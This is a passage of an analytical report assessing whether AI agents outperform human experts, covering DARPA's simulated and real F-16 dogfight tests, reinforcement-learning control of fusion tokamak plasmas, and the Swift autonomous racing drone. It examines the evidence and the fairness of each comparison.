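| Behind the opponent, pointing at it | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| The two aircraft tail to tail | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Nose to nose | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Opponent behind, pointing at the agent | 1 | 1 | −1 |

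This policy learned to treat a head-on pass as just as bad as having an enemy on its tail, which is close to how people learn to fly. The other two policies' rewards had no term penalising head-on passes. They depended on pointing at the opponent and on which aircraft had the other in its cone, so the policies learned to attack from any side, including head on. The competition's scoring also ignored the direction of an attack. This makes it less surprising that Heron's agent also came to rely on head-on attacks, which people rarely practise.

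Pope and colleagues also found that the same network could win a fight on one type of graphics processor and lose the identical fight on another. The outputs differed by only about one part in a million, probably because of how each processor rounded numbers, but these errors built up over 50 adjustments a second. The developers solved this by cutting off the extra decimal places. A real aircraft faces much larger disturbances from the air and its own sensors, so performance in simulation might not carry over to flight.

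### Five wins against one pilot

In the knockout rounds of August 2020, each pair of agents fought 20 times. Heron's agent beat Aurora Flight Sciences' by 17 kills to 2, then Lockheed Martin's by 16 to 4. It then fought a human pilot, whom DARPA identified only by his call sign, Banger. He had graduated from the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course and had more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft. They fought five times from neutral starting positions at various altitudes.

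Falco won all five fights in a total of about ten minutes. It turned hard towards Banger at the start and usually destroyed his aircraft on the first pass. According to the Center for Public Integrity, an American news organisation, Banger never fired a shot. In the last fight he survived the first passes and led Falco down towards the minimum altitude. This was a sensible plan, because Heron's agents had earlier flown too low in almost half of their defensive situations. But Heron had spent the months before the final correcting that fault, and Falco stayed above the limit.

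Five games are too few to show how much better Falco was, as the first section explained. Pope and colleagues report that at the final event, Lockheed Martin's agent also beat a graduate of the same instructor course 5–0. This second result makes luck a less likely explanation for the human defeats. But both matches used the same simulator and scoring, so any advantage those gave to machines would have affected both.

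### Whom the terms favoured

| Condition | Whom it favoured | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Exact data on both aircraft | Agent | It could use every measurement at once, without searching for the opponent |
| A cone instead of a gun | Agent | It did not have to learn when to pull a trigger, and steady aim scored continuously |
| No physical strain | Pilot | Hard turns in a real jet press on the body with several times the force of gravity |
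| Virtual-reality headset and replica controls | Agent | The pilot had to fight with unfamiliar equipment |
| No ban on close or head-on passes | Agent | The pilot had trained for years under rules that forbid them |
| No learning by the agent during the event | Pilot | He had watched the earlier fights and could change his tactics |

Exact data also helped Banger, through a headset display that the laboratory worked on with current and former pilots. It was meant to give him roughly the same information as Falco, including the opponent's distance and closing speed. But he had to look at the display, understand it and move his hands, while Falco received the numbers directly and could make tiny corrections ten times a second. Falco's advantage came from precise control as well as from its decisions, just as the StarCraft program's came partly from its speed.

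The head-on passes are harder to judge. In training, Air Force pilots must stay at least 500 feet apart and may not take gunshots from more than 135 degrees off the target's tail, which rules out head-on shots. Aviation Week reports that both aircraft routinely broke these limits in the simulator, and according to the Center for Public Integrity, Heron's agent, Falco, sometimes passed within 100 feet of its opponent. Banger said the habits built by these rules made him less comfortable taking such shots. Since the rules would not apply in a war, one could argue that Falco had found a better tactic.

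But the training rules also reflect a real danger in combat, because a pilot who destroys an aircraft at very close range may fly into the wreckage. In the scoring that Pope and colleagues describe, an aircraft lost only by being caught in the opponent's cone or dropping too low, so the agent was not penalised for a near miss. Falco's usual tactic might therefore work less well in a real fight, or work only for an uncrewed aircraft that its owner is willing to lose. Banger said he would love to have an autonomous aircraft take that shot at an enemy for him.

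The terms clearly favoured the agent. The two conditions that helped the pilot were real advantages, but they did little for him because most of the fights ended after one pass. Falco was better than Banger at the simulated game and aimed far better. The match is weak evidence about real dogfights, because Falco won through precise aim and close head-on passes, which the simulator modelled least realistically.

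The organisers partly agreed. DeMay and colleagues conclude that agents could surpass human experts, but list perfect information among the contest's unrealistic features. Colonel Dan Javorsek, the programme manager, said in DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) that the agent had consistently beaten a pilot "in this limited environment".

### From the simulator to the X-62A

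ACE next moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified F-16 that the Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base in California has long used for experiments. Learned agents first controlled it in December 2022, and the team had made 21 test flights by September 2023. Two pilots sat in the cockpit to monitor the agent, switch between versions and take over if necessary. They never had to take over during the dogfights.

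Unlike in the simulated contest, the agents now had to avoid overstressing the aircraft, hitting the ground or getting too close to the other jet, and they had to respect limits on where they could aim a weapon. During the programme, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. It could load a new version while the aircraft waited to take off, and pilots could switch between versions in the air. Valpiani told Defense One, in *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024), that this was a new way of developing aviation software. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, then ACE's programme manager, said that the flights had revealed remaining gaps between simulated and real tests.

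In September 2023 the X-62A fought mock battles against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The team started with defensive flying, went on to attacks, and finished with nose-to-nose passes. The X-62A began some fights at a disadvantage. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* quotes an officer at the school as saying the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were a little over a second apart. That distance was 20 times that of Falco's closest passes in the simulator, so these flights did not test the tactic that had beaten Banger.

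*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by an Air Force test pilot, notes that the X-62A had no real-world sensors for its agents to use and had not faced uncooperative opponents. The agents therefore did not have to find the other aircraft themselves or cope with an enemy that was hiding or jamming the X-62A's equipment. The flights showed that agents trained in simulation could handle the motion of a real aircraft, but did not test whether they could fight with the limited information a pilot has in combat.

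The Test Pilot School also tested a way of keeping agents within safe limits. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes software that alters unsafe commands and leaves the others unchanged. It uses control barrier functions, which measure how far an aircraft is from a limit and restrict how fast it may approach. In the simplest form, the permitted rate of descent per second might be one tenth of the aircraft's height above its minimum altitude. An aircraft 1,000 feet above the minimum could then descend at up to 100 feet per second, but at 200 feet above it, the maximum would be 20 feet per second.

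In September 2024 the filter software passed all 14 planned tests on the X-62A, including some in which the pilot tried to break the limits. These tests show only that the filter worked with a human pilot, but a reliable filter would make it safer to test an agent whose behaviour nobody can fully predict.

### The missing score

Officials never announced who won the September 2023 dogfights. They told reporters that the agents had performed well but, according to Defense One, withheld the win-loss ratio for "national security reasons". Hefron said the purpose was to show that the team could test such agents safely. Valpiani similarly defined trust as whether an agent achieves its objectives while following the norms that human pilots follow. The tests were a success by that measure, but it does not show whether an agent can beat a human pilot.

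Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, made the most informative later disclosure. In May 2024 he rode in the X-62A's front seat while three versions of the agent flew against an experienced F-16 pilot in about ten or twelve situations. Copp (2024), in *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard*, reports that the aircraft came within 1,000 feet of each other and that Kendall experienced five times the force of gravity. Afterwards he called the contest "roughly an even fight", according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force's Kendall* (2024). He estimated that the F-16 pilot had two or three thousand hours of experience and thought the agent would have done better against a less experienced pilot.

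Kendall had a stake in the result because he was planning a fleet of more than 1,000 AI-flown aircraft. He would have had every reason to report a clear win by the agents, so his modest description is more believable. It is still one passenger's impression of a demonstration, and it covers three versions that may have differed in skill.

Two other reports make stronger claims. Copp writes that some versions of the AI tested on the X-62A were already beating human pilots, but her article gives no source, score or setting for this claim. In December 2023, after a DARPA briefing on crewed and uncrewed fighters, Kendall said that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test" and attributed this to quicker reactions. DefenseScoop's account does not make clear whether he meant simulated or real fights, and his wording suggests that the result depended on the test's design.

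No American official has published a score showing that an AI agent beat a pilot in real aircraft. The Air Force has kept its results secret, so it may well have evidence of such a win. Based on the public evidence, an agent can fly a real fighter through a mock dogfight, obey the safety rules and perhaps fight about as well as an experienced pilot. This is an impressive engineering result, but it doesn't show superhuman performance.

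### Live sensors and ordinary fighters, 2025–2026

Other countries have begun similar flights. SlashGear's *A Human Pilot Battled An AI-Controlled F-16 In A Real Dogfight* reports that in June 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab announced it had completed the first test flights of Centaur, an agent from the European defence company Helsing, on its Gripen E fighter. Saab was describing its own product. Completing test flights shows that an agent can control the aircraft, but does not show whether it can beat a human pilot.

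In April 2026, in a test series called HAVE HEAT, one of the X-62A's agents received live data from an infrared pod, which detects an aircraft's heat and, unlike radar, does not give away its own position. New Atlas explains in *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* that such tests usually use simulated sensor data, and sometimes simulated targets, so that engineers can isolate one problem at a time. Real sensor data is noisy and often incomplete.

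Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, the official account written for the Air Force test unit at Edwards, confirms that agents used live infrared data to direct the X-62A towards an airborne target and intercept it, but gives no number of attempts or successes. Lockheed Martin, which made both the infrared pod and the agent, reported 27 intercepts in eight flights against a T-38 training jet (Lockheed Martin, 2026). Later press reports, including D'Urso's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026), repeat the company's figure, so they are not independent confirmation.

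The figure is hard to interpret, even if it is right. Lockheed Martin does not say how many intercepts the agent attempted, so the success rate is unknown. Neither account mentions whether the T-38 tried to escape, or how often a human pilot would have succeeded with the same data. An intercept is also only the beginning of a fight, because it ends with the aircraft in a good position to attack. The tests did remove one of the most artificial features of the earlier work, in which agents received the target's position without relying on a real sensor.

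Recent tests have also used ordinary fighters. On 16 July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was controlling a modified F-16 in flight tests at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The jet is one of a group that the Air Force and DARPA are converting under the VENOM programme. Engineers added equipment that lets an agent use the flight controls and sensors without changes to the jet's core software, and a pilot in the cockpit can take control with a switch. The modified jets began airworthiness flights in June, and the agent took control in July (Smith, 2026).

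The VENOM announcement reports no combat result. Researchers have had few chances to test agents in the air because there is only one X-62A, and the announcement matters mainly because converted F-16s should allow many more flights, including flights with several aircraft at once. Shephard's *AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US* quotes DARPA's programme manager as saying that the tests will progress from single aircraft to groups.

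### Beyond visual range

The new F-16s will serve a second DARPA programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), which deals with combat between groups of aircraft too far apart to see each other. In September 2026, Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* described mock dogfights by AI systems as routine and long-range combat as the next step. The Air Force wants this ability for its collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. Kendall said in 2024 that these jets could fight at close range but were better suited to attacking from a distance.

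Long-range combat is less of a closed-world problem than the simulated dogfight, in which Falco always had Banger's exact position. At long range, a pilot may have only a faint and uncertain sensor reading, and the enemy may be jamming the sensor or may not be where it seems to be. The task is therefore more like poker or Stratego than chess, except that no rulebook lists everything an opponent might do. AIR's plans include several agents working together with incomplete information, in conditions that may change after training.

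Valpiani, who by 2026 was managing the programme at DARPA, said many hard questions remained about how well combat AI would perform and how far people could trust it in the confusion of modern warfare. DARPA has not published any results comparing an agent with human pilots in this kind of fight.

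## Control of fusion plasma, 2022–2026

Learned controllers have steered plasma for a few seconds at a time in experimental tokamaks, which supply no electricity, so headlines about AI running a fusion reactor are misleading. ITER, the international project meant to demonstrate a tokamak reactor, is still under construction. None of these experiments involved a fission reactor, the kind that powers today's nuclear plants.

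DARPA could test a dogfighting AI against a human pilot, but nobody steers a plasma by hand, so a learned controller has to be compared with the conventional software that tokamaks already used.

### How a tokamak holds a plasma

Fusion requires a gas so hot that it becomes a plasma, in which electrons have separated from their atoms. Because these particles carry an electric charge, a magnetic field can hold the plasma, which no solid wall could do. One set of coils produces a field that runs the long way round the ring-shaped plasma. A strong current in the plasma adds a field that runs the short way round, so the combined field lines spiral. Other coils, called poloidal field coils, drive this current and push and pull the plasma into shape.

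A tall, narrow plasma keeps its heat better than a round one, but it is harder to control. The coils stretch it by pulling from above and below, so if it drifts upwards, the upward pull gets stronger and the drift speeds up. In one experiment, the growth rate of this vertical instability exceeded 1,400 per second. At that rate, a drift of 1 millimetre would grow to 10 centimetres in about 3.3 milliseconds if nothing corrected it.

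Losing control can cause a disruption, in which the plasma suddenly collapses and releases its energy into the machine. Small tokamaks survive this, but a few disruptions could permanently damage the parts of ITER that face the plasma.

Conventional control divides the work. Before an experiment, engineers calculate the coil currents that should produce the desired plasma. Separate feedback controllers then correct its height, its horizontal position and its current. Most are PID controllers, which use a simple formula:

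command = K₁ × error + K₂ × accumulated error + K₃ × rate of change of error

The first term reacts to the present error, the second removes small persistent errors, and the third reduces overshoot. Engineers must choose the three constants for each controller and keep the controllers from interfering with each other.

Controlling the plasma's shape requires another layer of software, because no sensor measures its boundary directly. Many times a second, this software must infer the distribution of current inside the plasma from magnetic measurements. These systems usually work well, but a new plasma shape can require a lot of redesign.

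### One network for 19 coils

In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind and EPFL replaced the separate controllers with a single neural network. EPFL, a Swiss university, operates TCV, a tokamak with a vessel 1.5 metres high. The network received 92 magnetic and electrical measurements and the experiment's targets. It set the voltage of all 19 control coils 10,000 times a second, without first reconstructing the plasma's shape.

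The policy network was trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator that calculated how the coils, the vessel and the plasma affect one another. Training usually took one to three days with 5,000 copies of the simulator running in parallel. The network had to be small because it had only 50 microseconds to calculate each set of voltages. A larger network with a memory estimated future reward during training but was not used in the experiments.

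To narrow the gap between simulation and reality, the researchers added sensor noise and delays to the simulator, and varied the plasma's pressure, electrical resistance and current distribution from one run to the next. TCV's power supplies sometimes stuck at zero when a coil's current changed direction, so the researchers also made the reward discourage currents near zero. The network then learned to apply a higher voltage to pass through zero quickly.

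The reward gave each objective, such as the right current or shape, a score between 0 and 1. It then combined the scores in a way that put most weight on the worst. A typical formula, with equal weights, is:

combined score = Σ x e^(αx) / Σ e^(αx)

Here x is the score for one objective, and a negative α gives more weight to low scores. Suppose α is −5, and the scores are 0.9 for the plasma current and 0.3 for the shape. The combined score is 0.33, although the plain average is 0.6. Raising the shape score to 0.4 increases the combined score to 0.44, while a perfect score for the current does not increase it at all. The network therefore could not make up for a bad shape with an excellent current. It also received a large penalty if it broke a limit and ended the simulation.

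On the real tokamak, the researchers considered an error of 2 centimetres in the boundary a reasonable aim. The network met it in all of these tests:

| Plasma | What the test involved | Error in the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Basic sequence | Raising the current, stretching the plasma and moving it by 10 cm | 0.75 cm |
| Elongated | A plasma 1.9 times as tall as it was wide | 1.6 cm |
| ITER-like | A shape proposed for ITER, with extra heating | 1.4 cm |
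| Negative triangularity | A D-shaped cross-section facing the opposite way from usual | 1.3 cm |
| Snowflake | Two crossing points in the field, moved from 34 cm apart to 6.6 cm | 0.65 cm |

The snowflake's crossing points, called X-points, guide hot exhaust towards chosen parts of the wall, and having two close together spreads the exhaust over more places. The network was less accurate at positioning the X-points, which were off target by 3.7 centimetres.

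In the most unusual test, the network held two separate plasmas, or "droplets", in the vessel at once for the full 200 milliseconds of the test while increasing their currents. Degrave and colleagues write that conventional methods could probably have done this too, but with far more design work. In another test, they specified only the plasma's position and current, and the network produced a rounder plasma, which eliminated the vertical instability.

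A conventional controller still had to create each plasma and hold it until the network took over. The network was not guaranteed to prevent disruptions and left small, lasting errors in some quantities. The researchers measured its accuracy against their targets, but did not report how accurately TCV's conventional controllers would have produced the same shapes.

### Accuracy and training time

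A follow-up by many of the same researchers suggests that the conventional controllers were still more accurate. In *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023), Tracey, Michi and colleagues described an "accuracy gap" between classical and learned controllers and tried to reduce it.

One cause of the persistent error was that the original network had no memory, so it could not distinguish a brief error from a lasting one. The researchers added the average error in the plasma current so far as an input, which works much like the integral term in a PID controller. In simulation, this greatly reduced the persistent error.

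They also made the reward stricter. The original reward gave full marks for a boundary within half a centimetre of its target, so training did not push the network to get any closer. With a reward that kept rising until the error reached zero, the average error in a simple simulated task fell by 65%, from 0.57 to 0.20 centimetres. In the harder snowflake task, a network trained with the strict reward from the beginning usually failed to form the shape, because it rarely got close enough to receive any reward. Training with the lenient reward first worked better.

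The improvement only partly carried over to TCV. For the simple task, the researchers compared three controllers, with one discharge (a single run of the tokamak) for each:

| Controller | Error in simulation | Error on TCV |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 0.69 cm | 1.21 cm |
| Updated training software | 0.35 cm | 0.70 cm |
| Updated software and stricter reward | 0.18 cm | 0.86 cm |

The controller that did best in simulation came second on the machine. The researchers suspect that the plasma's resistance was near the edge of the range used in training. But the difference between 0.70 and 0.86 centimetres is small given that the measurement method typically locates the boundary to within about 1 centimetre. The result is therefore only weak evidence about which of the two newer controllers was better, though it is good evidence that further gains in the simulator no longer brought much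 improvement on the machine.

A stricter reward also cut the X-point error in a real snowflake plasma from 3.7 to 1.7 centimetres, but the plasma began to oscillate vertically and disrupted 0.58 seconds after the network took control.

Training time was easier to improve. Each step of the simulation took about two seconds, so simulating one second of plasma took about five hours. In a long task, the network had to get through the early stages before it could train on the later ones. Tracey and colleagues divided one such task into three parts and started some copies of the simulator partway through. This reduced training from about 40 hours to 10, and the resulting controller worked on TCV without noticeable problems.

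### A larger tokamak

Next Step Fusion, a company in Luxembourg, applied the approach to DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego nearly twice the size of TCV. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) describes networks trained to control 18 shaping coils directly from magnetic sensor readings, 4,000 times a second. Each network took less than a day to train on a small computer cluster.

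The company trained its first networks on simulated plasmas that cooled during each run. These networks kept control of real plasmas with strong, steady heating, but less accurately, and in one discharge the plasma's outer edge moved much closer to the wall. The company then trained new networks on simulated plasmas whose temperature stayed constant during each run but differed between runs. Over 11 discharges, the average error in the boundary was mostly below 1.2 centimetres, and changes in heating no longer visibly affected the plasma's position. The X-point was still about 4 centimetres too high or too low.

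In one earlier discharge, the operators switched off DIII-D's fast vertical controller, which normally makes 20,000 corrections a second. The network held the plasma without it until the discharge ended. This was a good test of the network because the fast controller could otherwise have hidden the network's mistakes.

Again, the errors are measured against the targets, and there are no matching figures for the standard controller. In an interview with NS Energy, the company's chief executive, Aleksei Zolotarev, declined to claim an improvement before peer review. A version of the work has since appeared in the journal *Nuclear Fusion*, according to the references in *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026). Those references also list learned magnetic controllers for the Chinese machines EAST, HL-3 and EXL-50U.

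Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025) worked on the end of a discharge, when operators must reduce the current without causing a disruption. Their paper, *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV*, came from a collaboration that included EPFL, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American fusion company.

### Avoiding tearing modes

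A plasma can also become unstable from within. Its magnetic field forms nested layers, like an onion's. Each layer has a safety factor q, the number of times a field line goes the long way round the ring for each time it goes the short way round. Where q is a simple ratio, such as 2, a field line returns to its starting point after a few trips around the ring. Field lines there can break and rejoin to form "magnetic islands", which let heat escape. If the islands grow, the result is a tearing mode, the most common cause of disruptions.

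Higher pressure produces more fusion but tends to make tearing more likely. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, trained a controller to keep the pressure high without crossing the limit. They first trained a neural network on past DIII-D experiments to predict the pressure and the likelihood of tearing 25 milliseconds ahead. This network then served as the simulator for reinforcement learning, with the following reward:

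- If T is below k, the reward is β.
- Otherwise, the reward is k − T.

Here β is the predicted pressure on a standard scale, T is the predicted likelihood of tearing, from 0 to 1, and k is the highest likelihood the researchers will accept. If k is 0.5, the reward for a plasma with a pressure of 2.0 and a tearing likelihood of 0.4 is 2.0. Raising the pressure to 2.3 would increase the reward, but if that also raised the likelihood to 0.6, the reward would be −0.1. The controller could change the power of the beams that heat the plasma and the shape of its upper half.

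The researchers ran the learned controller in four discharges and described two others under conventional control:

| Control | Result |
|---|---|
| Conventional, target pressure 2.3 | Tearing at 2.6 seconds, disruption at 3.1 seconds |
| Conventional, target pressure 1.7 | Stable |
| Learned, k = 0.2 | Tearing at 5.5 seconds, then disruption |
| Learned, k = 0.5 | Stable to the planned end of the main phase |
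| Learned, k = 0.7 | Stable to the same point, at a higher predicted risk |
| Learned, with extra microwave heating | Disruption after an unrelated fault in the control of the plasma current |

The most cautious setting failed because the operators had imposed a minimum beam power that the simulator did not include. The controller responded to danger by reducing the power, but when tearing became likely, the power was already at the minimum.

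Four discharges are too few to estimate how often the controller would prevent a disruption. The comparison also favoured it, because the conventional controller was set to hold a fixed pressure and had no warning of tearing. The experiment is reasonable evidence that a system that predicts tearing can avoid it, but it does not show that reinforcement learning was necessary. A simple rule that reduced the beam power whenever the same predicted risk of tearing rose might have done as well.

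Seo and colleagues do compare one of their discharges with one from an earlier project that used such a rule with a less detailed prediction. Their controller reached a much higher β/q², a measure related to how much fusion power a reactor would produce relative to the power put in, with q taken near the plasma's edge. But they ran their plasma at a q of about 3 instead of 4, which raises this measure by 78% even at the same pressure. A lower q also makes tearing more likely, so the new controller had the harder task. The researchers would have had to run both controllers under the same operating conditions to separate the new controller's effect from theirs.

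### PACMAN and the ten cycles

Most of these controllers were one-off projects. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga et al., 2025; published in *Nuclear Fusion*, July 2026) presented PACMAN, a software framework for running many learned models on the same tokamak. It collects the measurements, runs the models, passes their results to controllers, and checks the commands against safety limits. If two controllers send conflicting commands to the same device, PACMAN sends neither and alerts the operators.

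The framework's developers describe five experiments:

| Task | Learned part | What chose the action | Time to run the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control pressure and a layer that slows heat loss | Policy from reinforcement learning | The policy | 0.8 ms |
| Avoid tearing modes | Prediction of tearing | Fixed thresholds | 0.6 ms |
| Predict bursts from the plasma's edge | Prediction of bursts | A separate controller outside PACMAN | 0.2 ms |
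| Suppress waves driven by fast particles | Detection of the waves | A proportional rule, like the first term of PID | 0.65 ms |
| Control density and rotation | Simplified model of the plasma | A conventional optimiser | 15 ms |

Only the first experiment gave a learned policy full control of its devices, within safety limits. In the others, machine learning supplied a prediction or a model, and more conventional methods determined the control actions. The tearing-mode controller used a simple rule of the kind that the 2024 experiment did not include for comparison. It redirected one of DIII-D's microwave heating beams to the vulnerable layer when the predicted probability of tearing passed 10%, a second at 20%, and so on.

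Rothstein told SciTechDaily that the whole framework typically runs in about 20 milliseconds. His colleague Hiro Farre Kaga said that in one experiment the model predicted a tearing mode about 200 milliseconds ahead, which is about ten cycles. The mirrors that aim the microwaves take about 100 milliseconds to affect the plasma, so the controller has to give the right command within roughly the first five cycles.

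Rothstein and colleagues acknowledge that PACMAN is too slow to control the vertical instability. Faster controllers still handle the plasma's position, while PACMAN adjusts conditions that change over tens or hundreds of milliseconds.

### RL4F: comparing controllers without a tokamak

Time on a tokamak is scarce, so researchers cannot test every new algorithm on one. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Plasma Control in Nuclear Fusion* (Bao, Sonker and colleagues, 2026) introduces RL4F, a benchmark that replaces the machine with 25 neural networks trained on about 18,000 past DIII-D discharges. The networks differ slightly, and how much their predictions vary gives an idea of the uncertainty. Each algorithm learns from a fixed set of simulated discharges, then must make the plasma follow a target that changes twice.

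The first version, in June, had four tasks: controlling the plasma's rotation, density, temperature and pressure at 33 points between its centre and its edge. By December the benchmark had six tasks and a place at the NeurIPS conference, according to 新浪科技's *不上真机，如何评测等离子体控制器？* (2026), a Chinese news report. None of the 12 methods tested was best at everything. RAMBO came first at controlling rotation, but its density error was about 2.3 times that of the best method.

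For each task, the best method's error was 20% to 55% lower than that of a program trained to imitate the recorded commands. Those commands came from real experiments, so this is the benchmark's closest comparison with existing practice. But imitation is a weak baseline for long tasks because its mistakes can compound, as they can in StarCraft. Two of the reinforcement learning methods still did worse than imitation at controlling rotation. The benchmark includes no PID controller or other engineered design.

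All these scores also depend on the accuracy of the 25 networks. Bao and colleagues report that policies trained on the same networks have worked on DIII-D itself. This is encouraging, but the 12 methods might still rank differently on the real machine.

### What "better than humans" could mean

Rothstein estimates that a focused human operator can respond within seconds. The network on TCV sends 10,000 sets of voltages per second, so it is faster than any person. PID controllers, which engineers were using long before 2022, are also faster than any person, so speed is a reason to automate a tokamak but not to prefer a learned controller.

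People do compete with learned systems in designing the controllers. Engineers plan the coil currents, tune the constants and revise both when physicists want a new shape. The main benefit that Degrave and colleagues claim is that a learned system can produce an equally good controller with less work, which would be an advantage over human experts. Their best example is the droplets, which needed only a new reward and a different starting point in the simulator. But they did not time a team of engineers on the same job, and their count of training days leaves out the work of building and adjusting the simulator.

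A fair test of control would compare the AI with a well-tuned engineered controller that has the same sensors, coils and targets. The published comparisons fall well short of that. Results for the magnetic controllers on TCV and DIII-D include error figures but no matching figures for the standard systems, and the tearing-mode experiment compared a controller that used a prediction with one that did not. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026) reports precise plasma shaping on TCV and more flexibility than the usual planning tools, but leaves routine use to future work.

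A proper test would be fairly simple to design. Operators could alternate the two controllers from one discharge to the next, as Luo and colleagues alternated days in their cooling experiments, and record disruptions as well as control errors in centimetres. The comparison should include model-predictive control, which is a stronger baseline than separate PID loops. DIII-D can already switch from its standard controller to a learned one in the middle of a discharge. Getting enough time on the machine is the difficulty. Subbotin and colleagues designed their software to take over at the end of discharges so that it would not interfere with other scientists' experiments.

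## Racing drones and a table-tennis robot, 2023–2026

Drone racing and table tennis have human professionals, unlike plasma control, so machines can compete directly with champions. The researchers have published most of the scores, which the US Air Force has not done for its test dogfights.

### Why physical contests are harder

In both sports, simulation differs from reality. For example, the airflow around a fast drone is too complicated to calculate at the speed training requires.

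A physical machine also acts on information that is late and partly wrong. A drone keeps moving while its camera records an image, its computer interprets the image and its motors change speed. Fast turns blur the image, and vibration disturbs the sensors that measure motion. Unlike a chess program, a drone can also carry wear or damage from one contest to the next, such as a camera knocked crooked when it hit a gate.

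In 2019 autonomous drones were still much slower than professional pilots. Fortune (2019) reported that the winner of a million-dollar contest between AI teams took 11 seconds to fly a course that the pilot Gabriel Kocher finished in six.

### How Swift learned to race

A human drone racer steers a small four-propeller aircraft through a series of gates while wearing a headset that shows live video from the drone's camera. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) presented Swift, an autonomous drone that raced against three champions using only the sensors and computer it carried. Some earlier autonomous drones had approached expert speed with the help of motion-capture cameras around the room, which measure a drone's position almost perfectly and are not available to human pilots.

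Swift first has to estimate its position. A camera unit tracks features in the scene and combines them with data from an inertial measurement unit, which measures acceleration and rotation. This estimate drifts badly at high speed, so a neural network also detects the corners of the gates. Using a map of the track, Swift calculates its position from where the corners appear in the image. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining uncertain measurements, uses this second estimate to correct the drift.

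The policy is a small neural network with two layers of 128 units. It receives 31 numbers, which describe the drone's position, velocity and orientation, the corners of the next gate, and the previous command. Its four outputs set the total thrust and how fast the drone turns about each axis. Human pilots give the same kind of command, and in both cases ordinary flight software converts it into motor speeds.

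The policy learned by reinforcement learning in a simulator, with this reward at each step:

reward = λ × (previous distance to gate − present distance) + view − abruptness − crash

λ is the weight on progress. If λ is 1, a drone that moves from 10 to 9.8 metres away from the gate earns 0.2 for progress. Hitting the gate subtracts 5 from the reward and ends the attempt. The view term rewards the drone for pointing its camera at the next gate, which keeps the position estimate accurate, and the abruptness term discourages sudden commands. Training took 50 minutes on one workstation, with 100 simulated drones flying at once.

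A policy trained only in this simulator would have flown the real drone poorly, so the researchers corrected the simulator with real flight data:

1. They let the policy fly the real track three times, for about 50 seconds in total, while motion-capture cameras recorded the drone's true path.
2. They compared this path with the simulator's predictions and with the estimates from Swift's own sensors.
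3. They added both kinds of error to the simulator.
4. They trained the policy further in the corrected simulator, with a fifth as much practice as before.

The errors in the drone's motion were largely predictable, so the simulator corrected each prediction using the five most similar recorded moments. For example, if the drone had accelerated by 2 metres per second squared less than predicted in those moments, the simulator subtracted 2 from its new prediction. The errors in Swift's position estimate were partly random, so the simulator generated a different plausible drift for each practice flight.

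Kaufmann and colleagues tested the value of these corrections in simulation. With perfect sensing and simplified physics, a conventional method that follows a precomputed path was fastest. With realistic physics or noisy sensing, neither that method nor two other learned policies completed a lap, but Swift did. This comparison favoured Swift, because only Swift had trained with the real data. The other methods got further when the researchers gave them the same information about sensor noise, but only Swift finished reliably.

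### Swift against three champions

An outside professional pilot designed the track, which had seven gates and a lap of 75 metres. The three human pilots practised on it for a week with drones of the same weight, shape and power as Swift. Each race lasted three laps.

Swift won five of nine races against Alex Vanover, the 2019 Drone Racing League world champion, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta, the winner of two international cups, and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper, a three-time Swiss champion. That is 15 wins in 25 races. If each side had an equal chance of winning each race, Swift would win at least that many about 21% of the time, so the results are good evidence that it raced at the champions' level, but not that it was better.

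Swift's fastest race was half a second quicker than the best human one. It took off about 0.12 seconds sooner than the pilots on average, which explains only part of the lead, and flew tighter lines through the sharpest turns. Of its ten losses, four came from colliding with the other drone, four from hitting a gate, and two from flying more slowly than the opponent. Swift had no information about its opponent and flew equally hard whether it was ahead or behind, while a human pilot with a clear lead can slow down to avoid a crash.

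Each side had some advantages. Swift reacted in 40 milliseconds, compared with an average of 220 for expert pilots. It also had an inertial measurement unit that measured the drone's movements, which a pilot on the ground cannot feel. The pilots had a faster camera, which captured 120 images a second compared with Swift's 30.

Swift and the human pilots had both prepared for one particular track, but Swift depended much more on the track staying the same. Its perception system relied on the track looking as it had during training, so a change in lighting could make it fail. Swift also wasn't trained to recover from a crash, whereas a human pilot can often keep flying after one if the drone still works.

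### MonoRace in Abu Dhabi

Outside organisers set the rules for the next major test, in which AI teams raced drones in an indoor hall in Abu Dhabi on 11 and 12 April 2025. The organisers supplied the drones, each with one forward-facing camera and an IMU. They banned motion tracking and did not let the teams measure the track precisely.

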